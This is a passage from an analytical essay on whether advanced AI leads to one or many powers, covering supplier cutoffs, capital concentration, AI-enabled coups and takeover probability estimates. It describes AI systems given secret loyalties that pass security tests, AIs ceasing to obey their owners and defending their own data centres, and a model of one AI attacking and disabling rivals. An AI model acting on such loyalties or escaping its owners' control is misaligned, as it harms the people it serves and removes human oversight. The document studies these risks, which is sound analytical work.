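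The cutoff would have done Cursor limited damage. OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, though Cursor's chief executive said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Developers could also have kept using the models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud service. Losing future models might have hurt more, if customers had left Cursor to get OpenAI's next model, Astra.

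OpenAI reversed its plan to cut off Cursor's access to its models. Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on November 12, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement has stronger protections on how the models and their output can be used. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

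OpenAI could set conditions for a firm that had just sold for $60 billion, but it may also have needed that firm as a customer. A small firm with one supplier and no rich owner would have much less to bargain with.

Other suppliers have used the same power. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models. As long as a supplier can enforce such a term, its customers can't use its models to become independent AI powers.

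### How control could narrow while systems multiply

Control can narrow through dependence on a few suppliers or through common ownership. During 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, including its Grok models, its supercomputer and the social network X, and then bought Cursor. The products still exist, but SpaceX now owns them all.

Control can pass to fewer people even if ownership stays widely spread. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that capital consolidates when pools of money get larger or when fewer people decide what to do with them. The paper predicts that AI will cause both. Once everybody can analyse public information equally well, the advantage goes to whoever has the most money to act on it. Investors might then do best by pooling their savings and letting a few people or AI agents manage them. A fund owned by ten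 million savers might have only one manager casting its votes. The paper notes that larger funds have not always done better than smaller ones, so its forecast depends on AI changing this.

Governments could concentrate control further. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* describes the extreme case, a nationalised economy under one AGI. In a milder case, a government leaves ten AI companies in private hands but orders all of them to refuse the same requests and put the army's work first. The government would then make the decisions on anything the orders cover, even though the companies still had separate owners.

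The number of people in control would shrink most drastically if leaders no longer needed other people's cooperation. Leaders need soldiers who are willing to shoot and officials who will carry out orders. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, allowing a handful of people, or even one person, to seize power, including in an established democracy.

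They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until a coup is possible.

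A secret loyalty would make any count of principals wrong. If a chief executive had planted one in the rented model, the 50,000 customers would seem to have obedient assistants until all the copies began to obey him instead.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty built in by one developer can't affect all of them. Using several suppliers would not stop a head of state whom all the suppliers' AI systems openly obey. For that, the AI systems would have to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can.

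The argument describes a risk and is not evidence that a coup is likely. The first route requires armed forces made up largely of machines. As long as soldiers are human, they can stop a coup by refusing to take part, but a leader with exclusive access to much better AI might find ways to persuade or bypass them.

### What keeps control spread out

Publishing a model's weights raises the number of people who control it more than anything else does. Thousands of organisations can then own a copy that its developer can't take back. The best open models are only months behind the leading models. A hospital can run a small open model on its own machines, but running a million copies takes a data centre. Open weights therefore spread the ability to use AI much more widely than the ability to use it on a very large scale.

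A supplier can demand less from customers who can switch to another. On the day OpenAI announced the Cursor cutoff, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. But customers with three suppliers are still subject to anything all three agree on or one government orders all three to do.

Shareholding gives many people a claim on AI companies. About 58% of Americans owned some stock in 2022. But shareholders normally get votes in proportion to their shares, so the richest owners have most of the influence, and many founders hold shares with extra votes. Shareholders may also learn too late what a company's leaders have done.

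Governments can use antitrust law to block a merger or to break up a company later, but breakups are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024. The court ordered remedies in September 2025 but did not grant the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. If AI ability doubles every four months, it doubles fifteen times during a five-year case. Blocking mergers is faster, but no one blocked SpaceX's purchase of Cursor.

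Antitrust law may also have to counteract a tendency toward monopoly in software. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) expects AI to favour natural monopolies, because a developer can deploy a better model on all available hardware almost at once. Goldstein and Salib take the opposite view in *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*, a 2025 paper that *How to Count AIs* cites. *How to Count AIs* itself describes where the gains will go as a hard question that depends on conditions in several markets.

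Rival states are the strongest obstacle to control by one group. Someone who seizes power in either the United States or China still faces the other. This rivalry does more to preserve a multipolar world than to preserve ordinary people's influence, since a world divided between two dictators is also multipolar.

### Who would own capital after full automation

If machines did all the work, people would depend on what they owned, and the owners of the machines would decide what the machines did. Trammell and Patel's 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the fullest recent argument that ownership would become extremely concentrated. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

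Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital needed workers. Extra hammers are worth little without workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. If robots can do all the work, extra robots stay useful and this correction stops. Capital's share of income, which has been between 20% and 40% in developed countries, would then rise towards 100%.

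Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to about 0.75 under full automation. They expect it to go higher because poorer households hold most of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. The Gini coefficient for ownership of public stock is well over 0.9. Even if everybody then faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, they think income inequality might settle around 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

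Unequal returns would widen the gap further, especially if growth were fast. Suppose large investors earn a fifth more than small ones for 50 years and everyone reinvests all their returns. With returns of 6% and 5%, a large fortune grows about 1.6 times as much as a small one. With returns of 120% and 100%, it grows about 117 times as much. Large investors can already buy into private companies that small investors can't, and these companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel grant that AI could narrow the difference by making such companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

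The results of other models also depend heavily on their starting assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a parameter, λ, for how strongly wealth determines who gets AI labour. When λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, and when it is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. Higher values turn small differences in wealth into large differences in AI labour. The paper assumes that wealth brings an advantage, so its results aren't evidence that wealth will do so. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) likewise gets its concentration of wealth from differences in returns. It also warns that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income came from housing and price markups, which have little to do with productive machines.

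The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the claim that workers' share would fall to nothing. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, he argues that this would happen only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. For capital to keep outgrowing labour, returns would have to stay high enough to attract savings however much capital there was. Fast progress makes that harder because it makes existing machines obsolete. If a robot costs $100,000, savers want a 5% return, and the robot loses 10% of its value to wear each year, it has to earn $15,000 a year. If better models cut its value by another 30% a year, it has to earn $45,000. Capital's share might therefore stop at 60% or 80%. Albrecht's point about obsolescence is sound, but he accepts that the same progress could work in the other direction by making new robots cheaper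 and more productive.

The number of powers depends less on capital's share of income than on who controls the capital. Still receiving 30% of all income would not by itself give workers any say over the AI systems. Trammell and Patel add that concentrated ownership of capital would bring political and military power even if it produced little income inequality.

Trammell and Patel propose a global, progressive tax on capital. Albrecht objects that while workers still matter, such a tax would hurt them, because less investment would make them less productive. Competition between states would also make the tax hard to keep. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all returns into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of that capital as the high-tax country after about eight years if annual returns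 are 5%, or after about seven months if they are 100%. Trammell and Patel, citing Davidson, warn that the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Competition between states could then end with one state dominant.

Trammell and Patel still think democracy could survive. Some scholars argue that democracy spread because industry needed workers who could organise, and that it will end when industry no longer needs them. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which many people may have even if nobody needs their work. This basis for democracy is precarious, since a government with loyal AI systems could use them to watch and disarm its citizens.

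In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions that may be false. One that matters a great deal here is that owners can still enforce their rights against the systems they own.

### Systems that serve no human principal

An AI system could end up without a human principal even if it never disobeyed anyone. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to go to family trusts and foundations that limit what later generations may spend, and note that AI agents may be much easier to bind to a fixed policy than people are. An AI trustee could keep investing a fortune according to its founder's written instructions long after the founder died, with no living person entitled to change them. A law that let AI agents run corporations and keep the profits could produce similar cases. The redistribution that *How to Count AIs* relies on would then work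 only while the corporations paid their taxes.

Systems might also stop obeying their owners and pursue their own goals. If many of them did so separately, the world could contain many powers and no human principals. People might still have a veto for a time, because a system that rents its computers depends on the company that owns them. People would lose that veto once the systems controlled and could defend their own data centres and power supply.

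The leader of an AI-enabled coup would be especially vulnerable if his machines stopped obeying him. To seize power with them, he would have to put them in charge of weapons and government offices and remove the people who could have restrained them, so nobody would be left to help him take back control. A successful coup would be some evidence that the machines had obeyed him, but only up to that day.

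## What probabilities the positions imply

Few people have published a probability that advanced AI will lead to a multipolar world. The better-known figures are for human extinction or one particular kind of AI takeover, and they imply odds on the number of powers only under further assumptions.

### What each position commits its holder to

Hanson's forecast that innovation will stay spread across the economy is unconditional, but his forecast in *The Age of Em* is conditional. He told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that he defines a scenario by a set of assumptions and then predicts what would follow from them. If another kind of AI arrives before ems do, the condition fails, and the book's forecast is neither right nor wrong.

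A conditional forecast adds to an overall probability only in proportion to the chance that its condition holds. Suppose a reader sees a 5% chance that ems arrive first and an 80% chance that an em economy would be multipolar. That adds only 4 percentage points to the reader's probability of a multipolar world. The reader must also estimate how likely a multipolar world is if ems don't arrive first. If that estimate is 50%, the total is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 52%.

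Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues, and Critch in his 2021 stories give no probabilities. A reader could be 90% sure of Drexler's model without holding any view about the number of powers. A patchwork described as "highly plausible" could have a probability of 20% or 70%.

Bostrom takes the clearest position on polarity itself. His support for the singleton hypothesis implies a probability below 50% that the world never has a singleton. He could still give a 90% probability to a multipolar world in 2100, since a singleton could form later.

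### Hanson's two small numbers

In a 2023 essay, Hanson put the chance of one feared scenario at "much less than one percent". In that scenario, an AI finds a far faster way to improve itself, which works on a very wide range of tasks and through many orders of magnitude of improvement. The AI also becomes an agent that acts on its own goals, those goals change radically as it grows, and its owners don't notice. Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson also gives less than a 1% chance to a fast AI takeoff that ends the world. In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts only that a sudden, concentrated takeoff was not a "zero probability scenario" but that people overestimated it.

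A world can become unipolar without most of that chain, so none of this implies a 99% chance of a multipolar world. If an AI improved itself enormously but stayed obedient, its owner could take control of everybody else. This would be a local explosion, but it would fall outside the essay's scenario because the AI's goals would not have changed. A treaty, a merger of AI systems or a conquest by one state could also produce a single power. As an invented example, someone could give 0.5% to Hanson's chain, 10% to an obedient AI that makes its owner dominant, 10% to a treaty or merger and 10% to conquest. If these don't overlap, they leave about 70% for a multipolar world.

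In the interview, Fitch says that Hanson also puts the odds that the forecast in *The Age of Em* is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. A long book of detailed predictions could hardly do better. If it made 100 independent claims, each with a 93% chance of being right, about 93 would probably be right, but the chance that all were right would be about 0.07%. We can therefore infer very little from this figure about whether an em economy would have many powers.

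### Numbers about catastrophe

In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* splits this into 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. He warned that these were rough guesses, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

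His figures don't distinguish a takeover by one AI from a takeover by many. He expects many AIs to gain power gradually, so much of the 22% may cover worlds that are multipolar at first. The 78% without a takeover is no easier to divide into worlds with one dominant power and worlds with several, since it includes any world in which one government rules through obedient AI.

Critch later gave odds that bear more directly on the question. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives humanity a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He puts 35% on extinction after people lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and another 50% on people gradually ceding control to AI afterwards, until pollution, exhausted resources or war kills everyone. He thinks most of the sudden risk falls before 2030 and most of the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040.

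The 50% covers only futures in which the first catastrophe doesn't happen. Those futures make up 65% of the total, so Critch's estimates imply about a 77% chance that humanity would succumb to the gradual process if it escaped the sudden one. He calls the gradual process multipolar, so his estimates also imply at least a 50% chance of a world with many powers for some period after AGI arrives. That chance would be higher if humanity survives in some multipolar futures.

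Critch's reason has changed since 2021, when critics told him that loyal AI systems would warn their owners. He now thinks obedient AI would not prevent the gradual catastrophe, because some owners would accept it. He expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, and to grow more powerful as that economy spreads. His evidence includes conversations with hundreds of colleagues, in which he met many AI developers who seemed comfortable with human extinction. People may express such views without being prepared to act on them, and 50% is a high probability to base on that kind of evidence. He describes his numbers as a conditional forecast that he hopes people will change.

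Critch's additional 50% is a share of all futures, so it adds the full 50 points. Scott Alexander uses "additional" differently in *My AI Opinions*. Given present safety efforts, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. He then gives an "additional 30%" chance that, if they don't eliminate it, human potential is permanently lost in some other way. If AIs that want to eliminate humanity always succeed, that 30% applies to the remaining 80% of futures, so it adds 24 points and brings the total to 44%.

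### Two direct estimates

*Fragmented Superintelligence (FSI)* (2026) gives a 55% to 65% chance that several superintelligent AI systems will coexist in sustained strategic competition. The paper appeared on Zenodo, a repository that does not review papers before posting them, so it deserves little weight without independent support.

In the online discussion that produced the conflict test, the participant who favoured the test put the chance of a unipolar takeoff between 50% and 90%. A takeoff counts as unipolar here if a single AI or a group of copies gets far enough ahead of the others, or if several AIs are so alike in values and outlook that they would not seriously fail to cooperate. The estimate leaves a 10% to 50% chance of a multipolar takeoff, which doesn't overlap with the paper's range. The disagreement may be larger than it looks, because lasting competition should be less likely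 than a takeoff that merely starts with several powers.

### A worked illustration

An estimate becomes easier to argue with when its parts are visible. The following figures are invented.

Let the probability of a fast takeoff be 0.3, and suppose a fast takeoff leads to many comparable AIs with a probability of 0.3. A slow takeoff then has a probability of 0.7, and suppose it leads to many comparable AIs with a probability of 0.8. The total chance of many comparable AIs is

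0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65.

Suppose the probability of many comparable AIs is 0.65. Suppose also that, if there are many, the probability that they act independently of one another is 0.7, and that, if they do, the probability that many human groups control them is also 0.7. The probability of all three is then 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.32. Someone could therefore think many comparable AIs quite likely and still give odds of about two to one against a world where many human groups control independent AIs.

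The other 0.68 includes about 0.14 for worlds where the AIs are independent but not controlled by many human groups. Those worlds are multipolar too, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is below 0.68.

The next table shows how the final 0.32 changes when one input moves by 0.2 in either direction and the others stay the same.

| Input | Starting value | Result if 0.2 lower | Result if 0.2 higher |
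|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Many comparable AIs after a fast takeoff | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Many comparable AIs after a slow takeoff | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| The AIs act independently | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Many human groups control them | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The last two inputs matter most, because they apply however fast the takeoff is. Changing the probability for takeoff speed by 0.2 changes the result by only about 0.05, although takeoff speed has received far more attention.

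Equal shifts can understate a disagreement, though. Some people are nearly certain that takeoff will be fast, and others that it will be slow. Certainty of a fast takeoff would give a result of 0.15, and certainty of a slow one 0.39. Moving the chance of independence from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the result by a similar amount, from 0.14 to 0.41.

The first input also depends on what counts as fast. Alexander measures the time from when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year and a 50% chance that it takes less than four. A starting value of 0.3 is therefore close to his view if "fast" means about a year, but too low if it means four years.

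### The polarity problem as a calculation

The model of attack and defence by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein can also produce a probability that one AI ends up dominant, if any power-seeking AGI exists at all. In the model, the leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The growth rate of AI ability affects the answer only if it changes one of these times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two ways to use the rule when the times are uncertain.

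The first needs only how the lag, the attack and the defence rank by length. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence is longer than the attack. In their example, someone who expects a lag of months but thinks an attack or a defence would take days gives 92% to these rankings. In the remaining 8%, the attack takes longest and the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the leader wins, so 92% is the minimum probability of a win. With a lag of six days and a defence of five, for example, the leader wins if the attack takes ten days but fails if it takes twelve.

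The second method assumes that each time follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out two cases, shown here with the times in days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one AI dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Nearly 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.3% |

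In the second case, the follower is ready after 18 days on average, 12 days before the attack. If the three times vary independently, the standard deviation of that margin is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the margin falls at least 2.75 standard deviations below its average, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

These extreme answers depend on great confidence in the inputs. Tripling all the standard deviations in the second case, with the same averages, would raise the chance that one AI dominates from 0.3% to about 18%. The 18% is approximate because the normal distribution would then include some impossible negative times. A realistic user of the model would be far less certain about how long it takes to disable a rival superintelligence.

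Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that an attack will probably take less time than either the defence or the lag, which favours a single winner. They reason from cyberattacks. If attacker and defender can each find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the attack will probably succeed. A defender who can find nearly every flaw does much better, so the advantage may shift to defence as both sides put more resources into finding flaws.

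A long lag can let an attack succeed however good the defence becomes. If the lag were four months, any attack that finished in less than four months would succeed, so better defences would help only if they also slowed the attack.

More complex versions of the model let the AIs choose whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 40. It gains by attacking if its chance of success is above one in six. If retaliation or lost trade cuts the value of a failed attack to zero, the leader needs a chance above one in two. An AI that isn't sure it is the leader also has reason to defend itself before attacking. Since developers keep some of their best models private, AIs are quite likely to be unsure whether they lead.

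Additional rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it had a 90% chance against each of ten rivals and the results were independent, its chance of beating all ten would be about 35%. But the same unknown, such as how fast an attack can be, might decide all ten contests, in which case the chance could be close to 90%.

The model leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by saying that AIs would have reasons to hide their strength and that a leader could take concessions and still attack later. They accept that large gains from trade might persuade the leader to keep an agreement, which would favour a multipolar outcome. The model also counts a follower as safe once it survives the first encounter, though a real rival might try again the next year.

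In the basic model, the three times determine who wins, and the size of the gap in ability has no separate effect. Bostrom gives an example in which the gap would matter. Two projects each need a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with most of the gain in the last three months, and one starts six months ahead. The leader reaches strong superintelligence before the follower's rapid growth begins, which Bostrom thinks would give it a decisive strategic advantage. He gives no probability for this. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the chance of winning depended on relative ability.

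The model's contest doesn't include governments or companies either, so its results can't simply replace the 0.3 and 0.8 in the worked illustration. Those figures also cover AIs that obey people.

### Multiplying many steps

Hanson's low probability for a runaway AI rests on the number of unlikely things that would all have to happen. Such arguments are valid but easy to misuse. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Multiplying a 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute that forecast, but the method was flawed because a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he looked and more likely to survive the fourth. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

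Correlation between steps can make a scenario much more likely. Suppose a scenario needs five steps, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be one where each step has a 90% chance or one where each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of all five is about 30%.

Some steps in Hanson's chain may share a common cause. If intelligence has a simple core, one discovery could bring improvement that is fast, general and very large, so those steps would tend to happen together. A simple core would do little to make other steps more likely, such as owners failing to notice that their AI's goals have changed. The correlation among the first steps is a reason to raise Hanson's estimate, but we can't tell from it by how much.

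Long lists of steps can also make an estimate too low, because people hesitate to assign a probability as high as 98% even to a step that is nearly certain. Ten steps at 98% each have a joint chance of about 82%, while ten at 85% each have about 20%. The worked illustration has the same weakness. Splitting "the AIs act independently" into four further conditions would probably make a world of many human owners look less likely without any new evidence.

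Leaving steps out causes the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. Counting the steps corrects for the way a vivid story, such as one of Critch's, can seem more believable as it gains details, although each detail makes the whole story less probable.

Lists of alternative routes can mislead too. Critch says he is confident that AGI will come soon because developers could build it in many ways. Alexander is encouraged by how many stories he can think of in which humanity keeps control. If ten routes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If all ten depend on the same condition and succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10%. Someone who thinks a single power could arise through an intelligence explosion, a coup, a treaty or a merger of AIs therefore has to consider how much those routes have in common before combining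 their chances.
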